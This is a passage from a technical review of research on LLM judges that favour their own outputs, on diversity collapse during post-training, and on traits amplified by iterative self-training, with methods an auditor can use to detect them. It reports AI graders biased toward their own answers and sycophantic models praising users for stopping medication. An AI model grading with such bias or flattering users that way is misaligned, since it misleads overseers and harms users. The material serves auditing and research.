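| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 points | 324 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 points | 58 |

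The smallest Qwen model's judgements were indeed close to random. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that, across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of measured self-preference exceeds the control. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no self-preference or a preference for the other model's answer.

The 10.4% figure is easy to misread because it averages percentage reductions across graders and tasks, and a grader with a negative excess counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Reversals in some graders can thus offset a real bias in others. For an auditor whose pipeline uses Llama-3.3-70B, the 23 points matter more than the average. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the remaining bias on MMLU may come from stylistic preferences that models acquire in post-training.

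The control has a weakness on open-ended tasks, because two answers can both be worse than a third without being equally bad. The subtraction may also cancel part of the grader's preference for its own style if the substitute answers come from the same model family, since they may share that style.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 requests on a ten-point scale, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it chose a designated answer when other models had written both.

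LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229. Eight models significantly favored their own answers and nine significantly favored other models', so an auditor can't assume that self-grading biases every model in the same direction.

These figures are less precise than they appear. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they rated the same answer, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. The baseline also counts each pair with either answer as the designated one, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the grader is consistent. This corrects for inconsistency but not for general tastes. A model that writes and prefers long answers would seem to favour itself, even if it rated other models'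 long answers just as highly.

Yang and colleagues included a useful test of whether each model can grade at all. They gave every model 100 pairs in which one answer was better by at least 2.5 points. Seven models chose the better answer less than 80% of the time, and four of those did little better than chance. A near-zero bias in such a model is not evidence that it grades fairly.

### Disguising the author

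Researchers can also test how much self-preference depends on style by rewording answers while keeping their content. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style. With an "attractive" style, Llama-3.1-8B's bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. With a humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's bias fell from 8.4 points to 5.9. Style therefore seems to account for a substantial part of the measured preference, but not all of it. However, the evidence that the rewriting preserved the content is weak, because it consists of a plot showing that the embeddings of one model's answers overlapped before and after rewriting.

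Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026) studies the effects of paraphrasing and of smaller changes, such as replacing words with synonyms. Roytburg and colleagues reran its set-up on QuALITY, whose multiple-choice answers let them check whether a preferred response is correct. With their control in place, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had no excess preference for their own wrong answers, while Llama 4 Scout still had an excess of 6.5 points. Paraphrasing therefore had no self-preference to remove in two of the three graders, and any effect on their verdicts would need another explanation, such as a change in how hard the answers are to judge.

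Developers could also use paraphrasing as a remedy, by grading a paraphrase of every candidate and then training on the original text of the winners. But a paraphrase leaves much of the fingerprint in place, as Sun and colleagues found. The paraphraser also adds its own style, which could make the text more familiar to a grader from the same family. And if the paraphrase removes the disclaimer, the grader can't penalize it either, so grading would stop selecting for the disclaimer directly but wouldn't make it less common.

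Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models grade selections that contained none of their own wording. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story constraints from the pool of 200 used in *Style over Story*. All ten then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. A simple classifier identified the selecting model half the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models had distinct tastes in constraints.

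In the raw ratings, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above other models', while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points below. But nearly every other grader also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each grader, and excluded two graders that gave almost everything the same scores. After this, self-preference was 0.003 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. With those two graders included, it was 0.18 points, but this was no longer significant when the analysis let the effect vary between graders.

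This is a clear null result for choices of content. It could mean that self-preference depends on wording, or that there was never much self-preference. Chae and colleagues also count it against the familiarity explanation, because each model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. That inference is weak, since the constraints were the same ready-made sentences whichever model chose them, and their wording would be about equally familiar in every selection.

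The same study found that labels had a large effect. Calling a selection "your own" instead of another language model's raised its rating by 0.43 points, whoever had made it. In a smaller experiment with research proposals, labels also raised overall ratings, by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, but lowered ratings for feasibility. A pipeline that tells the grader which answers it wrote, as some self-revision prompts do, could therefore create a bias unrelated to style. Developers can avoid this by leaving the labels out.

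### Rubrics, reasoning and panels

Rubrics can reduce self-preference, but Pombal and colleagues' results show that they don't remove it. Yang and colleagues had graders choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% across the four models they tried, all of which had favored their own answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was much smaller.

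Asking the grader to reason before its verdict is less dependable. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced the grader's preference for its own wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the effect was inconsistent, and several Qwen models showed more self-preference with reasoning than without. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning sometimes increased self-preference slightly.

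Developers sometimes use a grading panel that includes models under test. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven models respond to requests that could put children at risk, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the graders. Opus had 70% of the weight in the panel's score, and its answers had the second-lowest failure rate, 7.0%. GPT-5.4 had 25% of the weight and the highest failure rate, 58.0%, so being a grader didn't guarantee a model a good result.

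The panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.55 and 0.52 respectively. But a panel can agree well with people overall and still be lenient toward one of its own members. An auditor could detect this by comparing the failure rates that the panel and people assign to each model, and checking whether the gap is unusually large for the panel's members.

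### A difference-in-differences test

The same comparison can isolate a grader's preference for a single tic. The auditor collects the model's answers that contain the disclaimer and uses a script to copy each one without the disclaimer. A script is better than a model because a model might change other wording. Three sets of graders then compare each version with answers from an outside model. The invented numbers below show how often the model under test wins.

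| Version of the model's answers | Own grading | Unrelated graders | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disclaimer | 64% | 56% | 50% |
| Without the disclaimer | 58% | 55% | 52% |
| Effect of the disclaimer | +6 points | +1 point | −2 points |

Looking only at the first row, an auditor would find a 14-point gap between the model's own grading and people's. But six of those points remain after the script removes the disclaimer. They may come from other stylistic habits, from poor grading or from a different view of quality. The difference-in-differences estimate subtracts them:

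(64 − 50) − (58 − 52) = 8 points

With the unrelated graders in place of people, it is

(64 − 56) − (58 − 55) = 5 points

The model's grading favors the disclaimer by eight points more than human grading does. Five of those points are specific to the model, and the unrelated graders share the other three.

To turn these win rates into values of q, the auditor can use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the disclaimer's bonus is the change it makes to the log-odds of winning. Under the model's own grading this is

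δ = log(64/36) − log(58/42) ≈ 0.25

which gives q = 1/(1 + e^−0.25) ≈ 0.56. The same calculation gives 0.51 for the unrelated graders and 0.48 for people. Self-preference therefore contributes about 0.05 to q. In the recursion given earlier, a tic that starts in 10% of answers would reach about 27% after ten rounds of the model's own grading, compared with 12% under the unrelated graders.

Graders could also compare the two versions directly, which would give q without any conversion. But the answers would be identical except for one sentence, so the deletion would be much more noticeable than in normal grading.

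The test needs a large sample. With *n* independent comparisons in each of the four cells, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√n, or 3.2 points for 1,000 comparisons and 1.6 points for 4,000. The five-point difference from the unrelated graders would be hard to distinguish from chance with 1,000 comparisons per cell but clear with 4,000. Using the same prompts and the same outside answers in every cell usually reduces the error further.

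The earlier studies suggest several precautions. The auditor should present each pair in both orders, leave out author labels and first check that every grader can recognize a clearly better answer. The unrelated graders should not have trained on the model's outputs, because such training can make them favour its answers, an effect known as preference leakage. People should also read a sample of the edited answers, in case deleting the disclaimer has left an awkward opening that a grader would rightly mark down.

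If the auditor has access to the grader's token probabilities, they can use the same data to test the familiarity explanation. If that explanation is right, the disclaimer should raise scores most on prompts where it lowers the perplexity of the whole answer. If it raises scores equally on all prompts, the grader probably favours it for some other reason, such as a rubric that rewards caution.

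## Tracking lexical and semantic diversity through training

Diversity measures score how much a model's answers differ from one another, so they can detect a general narrowing that a list of known tics might not cover. But a model's wording can become more varied while its ideas become less varied, so an auditor who measures only one of the two could miss the change or get its direction wrong.

### Measures of wording and meaning

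Suppose that two models each answer the prompt "Name something blue" four times.

| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| Blueberries are a good example. | You could list some blueberries. |
| One blue item is blueberries. | You could list some jeans. |
| You could list some blueberries. | You could list some ink. |
| Try blueberries, which look blue. | You could list some sapphires. |

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences divided by the total number. Each answer here contains four two-word sequences, which makes 16 per model. All of Model A's are different, so its distinct-2 score is 1. Model B repeats "you could", "could list" and "list some", so only 7 of its 16 are different and its score is 0.44.

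Self-BLEU measures how much of each answer's wording also appears in the other answers, so a high score means little variety. It combines the overlap for word sequences of several lengths. For two-word sequences, the overlap is zero for Model A and 75% for Model B.

Embedding distance is one minus the average pairwise similarity of the answers' embeddings. If every pair of Model A's answers has a similarity of 0.9 and every pair of Model B's has a similarity of 0.4, the distances are 0.1 for Model A and 0.6 for Model B.

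The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, it takes the K × K table of similarities, divides it by K, finds the eigenvalues λ and computes

Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The result is 1 if all the answers are identical and K if they have nothing in common.

To compute semantic entropy, a person or model groups the answers by meaning. The entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Model A's answers form one group and Model B's form four.

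| Measure | Model A | Model B | More varied by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 1.00 | 0.44 | A |
| Self-BLEU, two-word part | 0 | 0.75 | A |
| Embedding distance | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |
| Vendi score | 1.4 | 3.3 | B |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.39 | B |

Model B overuses certain phrasing, which has little effect on measures of semantic diversity. Measures of lexical diversity don't detect that Model A repeats one idea in different words.

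Length also distorts distinct-n, because a longer text repeats more of its words. Answers in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop more than doubled in length, which could lower the score without any change in style. A corrected version, expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), divides the number of different sequences, U, by the number expected from T random draws out of a vocabulary of V items:

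EAD = U / [V(1 − (1 − 1/V)^T)]

Real text isn't a uniform random draw, so the correction is only approximate. Comparing samples with the same number of words is simpler.

Two measures of lexical diversity can disagree even on samples of equal length. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations without a grader. In samples of 13,000 words, the last generation used 24% fewer different words than the first. But its collision entropy, −log₂ Σ*p*², where *p* is each word's share of the text, rose by 0.91 bits. Collision entropy depends mainly on the most common words, which had come to make up a smaller share of the text.

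For example, if a text uses only four words, one making up 70% of it and the others 10% each, its collision entropy is 0.94 bits. If one of the rare words disappears and the remaining three words become equally common, the collision entropy rises to 1.58 bits.

Srivastava used a sampling temperature of 1 for that training text. At 0.7 both measures fell, and at 1.25 both rose, so sampling temperature alone can determine whether a model appears to gain or lose variety.

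Measures of semantic diversity also have weaknesses. The Vendi score is usually computed from the same embeddings as embedding distance, so agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation. Semantic entropy depends on the judge that decides which answers mean the same thing. Nonsense can also score high on embedding distance. When Kong and colleagues trained models to move away from the embeddings of earlier messages, measured semantic diversity rose, but the models reused a small set of words and their writing clearly got worse.

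### Losses at each stage of Olmo 3

Most large models go through several stages of training after pretraining, and comparing only the first and last versions can't show which stage reduced variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a version from every stage. Each checkpoint generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks. The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

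| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the measurements cover only their final answers. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

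The two SFT figures aren't independent, because the Instruct lineage starts from the Think model after SFT. By then, variety had fallen to 38% of the base model's level, and the second round of SFT raised it to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to data from a wider range of sources. This is plausible, but the second dataset also left out the reasoning and added other kinds of task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wider range of sources.

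DPO removed more variety from Instruct, which had more left to lose. Instruct's preference data also included pairs judged by GPT models, so AI feedback may have contributed to the loss, but the study doesn't measure how much. This would not count as self-grading, because GPT models aren't closely related to Olmo.

Reinforcement learning partly reversed the loss in the Think lineage, mostly on code and summarization. In Instruct, it reduced variety by 5 points on average and by 37 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The RL-Zero models, which had only reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's variety. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because most of these models had also changed little in other ways. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model.

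On a story-writing task, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base model and the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The base model's 16 stories were equivalent to 6.9 different ones, and the final model's to 2.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the trained model uses varied language to express similar content, as Model A does in the example. However, EAD also falls when text repeats within a single story, and base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, so part of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each story.

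GPT-4.1-mini preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. The stories may have improved as they became more alike, but an AI judge's preference for conventional stories could produce the same result.

Some lost variety is also harmless because it comes from wrong answers, which can differ in many ways. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. Less than a tenth of the drop remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but more than four fifths remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

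Turning off the Think models' written reasoning doubled the embedding distance for summaries of Reddit posts from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This contradicts the paper's statement that turning off reasoning did not restore variety. The summaries also got worse, winning 13% of comparisons with reference summaries instead of 38%. An auditor should therefore keep the reasoning setting the same in every round.

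### Narrowing under checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a model's ideas even when a program supplies the reward. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions written by stronger models, then trained them further with rewards for correct answers. They gave the versions from before and after reinforcement learning the same 200 partial solutions to mathematics problems. Each version wrote 128 continuations of each partial solution, and GPT-OSS-120B grouped the continuations by meaning.

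| Change after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations in the largest group | +3.3 points | +7.0 points |
| Semantic entropy | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Number of groups | −2.25 | −7.97 |

A language model did the grouping but was not used to compute the reward. Two people checked 100 of its decisions and found five errors.

In a second test, Saha and colleagues measured how strongly models preferred one ready-made continuation to another. The narrowing went beyond style, because in all four pairs of models the version trained with reinforcement learning had stronger preferences between steps with different meanings. In three pairs, this difference was larger than the difference for two wordings of the same step, although one of those three results could have been due to chance.

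The researchers also used mazes, where a model can only move left, right, up or down and wording plays no role. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 7.6% to 13.0%. When the researchers blocked every move into a wall, the model without reinforcement learning rose to 62.6%, while the model with it reached only 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model to avoid walls but also made it less likely to try other valid routes.

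These results cover only mathematics and mazes, and the comparison is with fine-tuned models rather than base models. But they show that semantic diversity can fall without a grader that has its own preferences.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens common answers faster than equally good rare ones. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the loss of variety follows from maximizing average reward. In a simple case, a model solves a problem by algebra 50% of the time, by drawing a diagram 30% of the time, and incorrectly otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, so the average reward is 0.8. A basic update changes the score behind each method's probability in proportion to

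*p* × (reward − average reward)

This is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for algebra and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the diagram. Algebra's lead grows even though both methods earn the same reward. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) likewise argues on theoretical grounds that several common training objectives, including DPO's, each reduce variety in a different way.

A drop in variety after training with AI feedback is therefore weak evidence that the grader caused it. In Olmo 3, imitating two other models caused the largest drop, and in *BODHI*, training with a program that checked answers was enough to reduce the models' variety.

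### Losses over repeated rounds

Olmo lost variety while going through each training stage once, so its results don't show what happens when a developer repeats a stage. A large loss at one stage can also hide a small one that accumulates. A loop that removes 4% of the remaining variety each round takes 24 rounds to match the 62% that the Think lineage lost in SFT. An auditor who starts measuring after SFT would miss the loss during SFT, and one who compares only the base model with the final version could miss that variety is still falling.

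In theory, repeated rejection sampling need not narrow the range of methods a model uses. Suppose the model in the previous example trains only on its correct answers. Algebra then makes up 62.5% of the training data and diagrams 37.5%, the same five-to-three ratio as before. If the next model reproduces these proportions exactly, the ratio stays the same.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found in *Progress or Regress?* that variety fell over repeated rounds of training. They had models answer each problem 50 times, sorted the results with an answer key, and trained the next model on them. They tried SFT on correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a mixture of the two.

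Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62% to between 69% and 73%, depending on the method, but over the rounds its answers became less varied in their word sequences, embeddings and equations. Wu and colleagues called the combination of higher accuracy and weaker abilities elsewhere "self-improvement reversal". Variety fell among both correct and incorrect answers, so removing errors can't explain the whole drop.

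The researchers also looked at problems that a later model solved but the first one had failed. With up to 64 attempts, the first model could solve nearly all of them. Later rounds mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce.

An answer key doesn't assess style, so this experiment can't show that a model grader would narrow writing over rounds. Some of the narrowing may also have come from the sampling settings rather than the answer key. Wu and colleagues generated the training answers at a temperature of 0.75 and a top-p of 0.95, which both favor typical text.

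Newer work shows that variety among the candidates can matter as much as how the developer selects from them. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own answers to hard programming problems. In some runs, the model first listed several approaches and then wrote a solution using each. The table shows how often at least one of 64 attempts was correct on two problem sets from outside the training benchmark.

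| Training data | Problems solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.2% |
| Correct answers from ordinary sampling, 4 attempts per problem | 5.2% |
| Correct answers from ordinary sampling, 64 attempts per problem | 6.5% |
| Correct answers from listed approaches, 4 attempts per problem | 17.5% |
| Incorrect answers from listed approaches, 4 attempts per problem | 14.8% |

Ordinary sampling mostly produces approaches a model already favors, and a selector can't choose an approach that isn't among the candidates. But this was a single round of training, and a success rate over many attempts measures variety only indirectly.

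Results from the first few rounds can also mislead. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), a single model trained on its own output did better at first than groups of models trained on their shared output. For OPT-125M, this advantage lasted less than four rounds, after which the single model's perplexity rose quickly. Over ten rounds, a group of four did best. The experiment had no grader and measured how well the models predicted text, not how varied their output was, but it suggests that an audit of two or three rounds may be too short.

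### What to log in each round

Ordinary training logs can't show how selection affects the variety of answers to a prompt if the grader keeps only one answer to each. A separate test can. In each round, the current model writes 64 answers to every prompt in a fixed test set. The auditor divides these into 16 groups of four, has the grader pick one answer from each group, and picks another at random. This gives 16 graded picks and 16 random picks per prompt, and the immediate effect of selection is

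D(random picks) − D(graded picks)

where D is any measure that rises with variety. Using equal numbers matters because most of the measures depend on how many answers they compare.

The auditor should calculate the following for both sets of picks and for a fresh batch of answers from the next model:

- **Wording:** tic rates, distinct-n and the number of different words, all at a fixed total word count. Collision entropy helps to show whether rare words are vanishing or common ones are taking over.
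- **Meaning:** embedding distance, plus semantic entropy on a smaller sample. Liu and Han also tracked how far the average embedding had moved since the start, which can reveal a shift to a new subject even if variety stays the same.
- **Categories of ideas:** the share of answers in each category. In 50 steps of reinforcement learning, *REI* (2026), a study of training models to generate ideas, found that distinct-2 fell by only 2% to 8%, depending on the method, while the ideas drifted toward one category.
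- **Quality:** accuracy where a program can check it, variety among correct answers, and perplexity under a separate fixed model to catch nonsense.
- **Settings:** temperature, top-p, random seeds, answer length and whether the model reasons before answering.

The next step is to compare these measures between the graded run and the random-selection run described earlier. The table lists the main patterns and their likely explanations.

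| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Graded picks are less varied than random picks, and the gap between the two runs grows each round | Selection by the grader |
| Both sets of picks are equally varied, and both runs narrow at the same rate | Sampling settings or training |
| Variety drops once and then stays level | A single-stage loss, such as imitation of a narrow dataset |
| Variety falls overall but not among correct answers | Removal of errors |
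| Wording narrows but meaning doesn't | Stock phrases, which the tic counts should identify |

Any grader with consistent preferences, even an unrelated one, would produce the first pattern. To isolate self-preference, the auditor can have unrelated graders pick from the same groups of four, as in the earlier test with the disclaimer.

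## Testing whether a trait grows over repeated training rounds

The most direct test for amplification is to give a model a trait, train it on its own output for several rounds, and measure the trait after each round. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* reports such a test on more than 1,000 models. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing. In most runs, the trait stayed about the same or faded. It grew reliably only in a form of preference training where every pair favored the newest model's answer.

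### Planting and scoring a trait

The researchers used seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- lucky, a superstitious optimism
- sycophancy
- hopelessness
- misanthropy
- misalignment, which here meant reckless financial advice
- pessimism about NVIDIA's stock

These traits are broader than a verbal tic, but bliss and lucky have their own stock vocabulary, such as "the Spiral" and "golden thread", so they are reasonable substitutes for a style.

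To plant a trait, the researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples written by a language model, and called the result the seed model. The number of examples needed varied, so for each trait they looked for the smallest sets that raised the trait score above 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. In each later cycle, the current model answered questions about everyday dilemmas, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the initial model on the answers (reset training), without using a grader to choose among them.

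After every cycle, the model answered 12 fixed questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers averaged the scores GPT-4o-mini might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If it gave 75 a probability of 0.4, 80 a probability of 0.3 and 70 a probability of 0.2, the answer's score was about 75.6. Writing s for a model's average trait score, a run counted as amplification if

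max over cycles *j* ≥ 4 of [s(model *j*) − s(seed model)] ≥ 15

The researchers chose 15 points to stay above the noise between repeated runs. The rule is lenient about traits that fade, since one high score is enough, but it can miss slow growth. In the earlier recursion with q = 0.55, the tic's frequency rose only about 13 points in ten rounds. Trait scores and frequencies are different measures, but an auditor who borrowed the threshold would also miss growth that slow.

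### Imitation mostly preserved or weakened the traits

In supervised fine-tuning, whether a trait grew depended on tiny differences in the data. The lucky trait grew with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger datasets made traits more stable but didn't make them grow. With 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, the bliss score stayed roughly constant, and in some runs it persisted for 20 cycles.

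Chance could explain much of this pattern. By the sampling error formula given earlier, a trait found in half of a model's answers would typically move by about 9 percentage points per round if the next model copied 30 answers, but by 1.6 points if it copied 1,000. Small datasets should therefore produce some steep rises and falls.

The replications support the same conclusion. The researchers used new random seeds to rerun settings that had produced amplification. When they kept the original seed model, 43 of 170 runs amplified the trait. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 did. With the original seed model, amplification varied by trait, from none of 20 runs for lucky to 20 of 30 for hopelessness.

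The figure of 1 in 170 makes the growth look more fragile than it is, because retraining often failed to give the seed model the trait at all. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 seed examples moved the seed model from the 5% threshold to the 40% threshold, and two more examples took it past 80%. A retrained seed model could therefore easily start with almost no hopelessness to pass on.

The text also tended to degrade as a trait grew. The lucky model ended up writing mostly strings of emojis. A hopeless Llama-3.3-70B repeated "I'm sorry, I'm sorry", and a hopeless Qwen3-4B often echoed the prompt. A developer would notice these failures quickly, but sycophancy was harder to spot because the amplified models still wrote fluently while praising users for stopping their medication or maxing out their credit cards.

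The researchers ran a similar test on documents, to imitate how model-written web pages enter pretraining data. Models continued neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and the next model trained on the resulting documents. A trait grew in 12 of 270 runs: bliss in five, pessimism about NVIDIA in five and misalignment in two. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per cycle but persisted or faded with 50. Some of these cases recurred when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate, so chance may not explain all of them.

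### Preference training with weights carried over

For DPO, the researchers paired a chosen answer from the latest version of the model with a rejected answer from the initial model. In the continual runs, each cycle started from the previous cycle's weights. The luck trait grew steadily in Qwen3-4B-Instruct across most settings and reached an extreme in some runs. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely rose.

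When the researchers restarted every cycle from the initial model, growth in the trait mostly disappeared. The trait grew only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset of 600 pairs per cycle, and even then it stopped growing after the second cycle.

| Method | Each cycle starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Initial model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| SFT, hopelessness only | Previous cycle | Same pattern as with resets |
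| Documents | Initial model | 12 of 270 runs amplified |
| Documents, Qwen3-4B-Instruct only | Previous cycle | No amplification |
| DPO | Previous cycle | Lucky, bliss and misanthropy grew |
| DPO | Initial model | Almost no amplification |

Carrying weights over is therefore not enough to make a trait grow. SFT and document training give the model a target to copy, and once the model matches it, there is little left to learn. DPO, by contrast, rewards a difference between two models, and in the continual runs that difference widened with every cycle.

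The DPO formula shows why the starting weights matter so much. Let D be the gap between the current model and the initial model in the log-odds of writing a tic. If the chosen answers come from the current model and the rejected answers from the initial one, the ideal DPO solution raises the log-odds by D/β above those of the model where the cycle starts. Real training covers only a fraction *e* of that distance. With k = e/β, the next gap is

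- continual: D′ = (1 + k)D
- reset: D′ = kD

The gap always grows in continual training, but in reset training it grows only if k is greater than 1. Suppose the tic appears in 10% of the initial model's answers and 20% of the seed model's, and k is 0.5. After four more cycles, the rate is about 87% in continual training and 10.5% with resets.

This calculation is simplified, and it doesn't explain why growth stopped after two cycles in the 600-pair runs. One pass through the data can probably change a model only by a limited amount, however different the paired answers are. The two conditions also differ in total training. After five cycles, a continually trained model has received five cycles of updates, while a reset model has received one. A single long run on the same number of pairs would show how much of the growth comes from repeatedly generating new answers and how much from additional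 training.

The damage from continual DPO was also less visible. GPT-4o-mini's coherence scores stayed high in most of the lucky runs. But in the runs the researchers examined closely, average sentence length collapsed by the fourth cycle, and the blissful answers turned into strings of short reassurances such as "You're not broken. You're not failing." An auditor who relied on a coherence score would miss this clear change of style.

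The study also tracked the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It rose as the lucky trait grew, then fell sharply in the three runs where coherence also dropped. A trait can therefore spread while the model's word choice becomes less predictable, so a diversity measure alone would not reveal the spread.

### A preference that no grader expressed

The DPO result provides little evidence about self-preference, because the researchers marked the newer model's answer as the chosen one in every pair. No grader read the answers, so the study could not measure whether a grader would have favored the newer model's answers. The set-up represents users who always prefer the latest version of a chatbot.

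The pairs do create a selection advantage, and it can be calculated. Suppose the newest model writes a tic in 20% of its answers and the initial model in 10%. Among pairs where only one answer has the tic, the chosen answer has it with probability

q = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

Once the newest model's rate reaches 50%, q is 0.9, much higher than the 0.55 or 0.56 used in earlier examples. The value of q also increases as the model changes.

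In ordinary self-grading, both candidates come from the same model, so the tic would grow only if the grader preferred the tic itself or something that tends to accompany it. The DPO experiment shows what can happen when training consistently favors a trait. A biased grader might cause training to do that, but the experiment doesn't show that it would.

The lucky trait still grew reliably when the researchers took the rejected answers from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model. A developer who pairs a new model's answers with an older model's, and usually prefers the new ones, could therefore reproduce this loop by accident.

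### Experiments in which a bias grew

Other researchers have found more growth. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, apply a theory of how human languages change, called iterated learning. Each learner in a chain infers a rule from its predecessor's examples, then produces examples for the next learner. By Bayes' rule,

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

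The last term is the prior, the learner's bias before it sees any examples. The paper proves that if all the learners share a prior, the chain eventually settles on a rule that the prior favors. If a filter between generations excludes some rules, the chain settles on one that the prior favors among the rest.

The proof assumes that every learner adopts the most probable rule. If learners drew a rule at random in proportion to its probability, each rule's long-run frequency would match its prior probability, so no bias could grow beyond the prior. Low temperatures and similar sampling settings make a language model behave more like the learner in the proof.

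This theory also helps to explain the idempotence results. Each cycle restarted from the initial model, which had a prior against the planted traits because they were foreign to it. A model's own tics are part of its prior, so they may last longer than planted traits. The study's many cases of decay are therefore only weak evidence that these tics would fade too.

Ren and colleagues' experiments support the idea that existing biases grow. In one, a model repeatedly invented acronyms after reading examples from its previous round. When 4 of the 20 starting examples were common words, common words made up about 94% of the final output. When the researchers passed only uncommon examples to the next round, common words made up 25%. The model's weights stayed fixed, so all the change came through the prompt.

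Ren and colleagues' test with changing weights is closer to a real pipeline. Llama-2-7B wrote several answers to each prompt, a separate language model ranked them for helpfulness, and the researchers used DPO to train Llama on the best and worst. Answers kept getting longer as training continued. When the grader was told to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and helpfulness stayed high, but a stronger instruction made the answers much less helpful.

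This is good evidence that a grader's preferences can make a trait grow over repeated rounds, because the researchers changed only the grader's instructions. But the grader was a separate model, so the growth in length didn't require self-grading.

A bias can also grow without a grader. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, repeatedly trained GPT-2 on its own continuations of political news and found that its output leaned increasingly to the right. Three methods of limiting model collapse did not stop this. In simulations, bias grew even without sampling error, so chance can't be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues used a much older and weaker model than those in the idempotence study, and GPT-2 may already have had the bias they measured. Either difference could explain the opposite result.

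Dataset size may also matter. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an iterated-learning experiment with 50,000 passages per generation and argues that this much data slows the growth of a bias without eliminating it. If so, the stable runs with 250 or 1,000 answers might eventually have drifted, although some runs showed no growth over 20 cycles, which is evidence against a fast effect.

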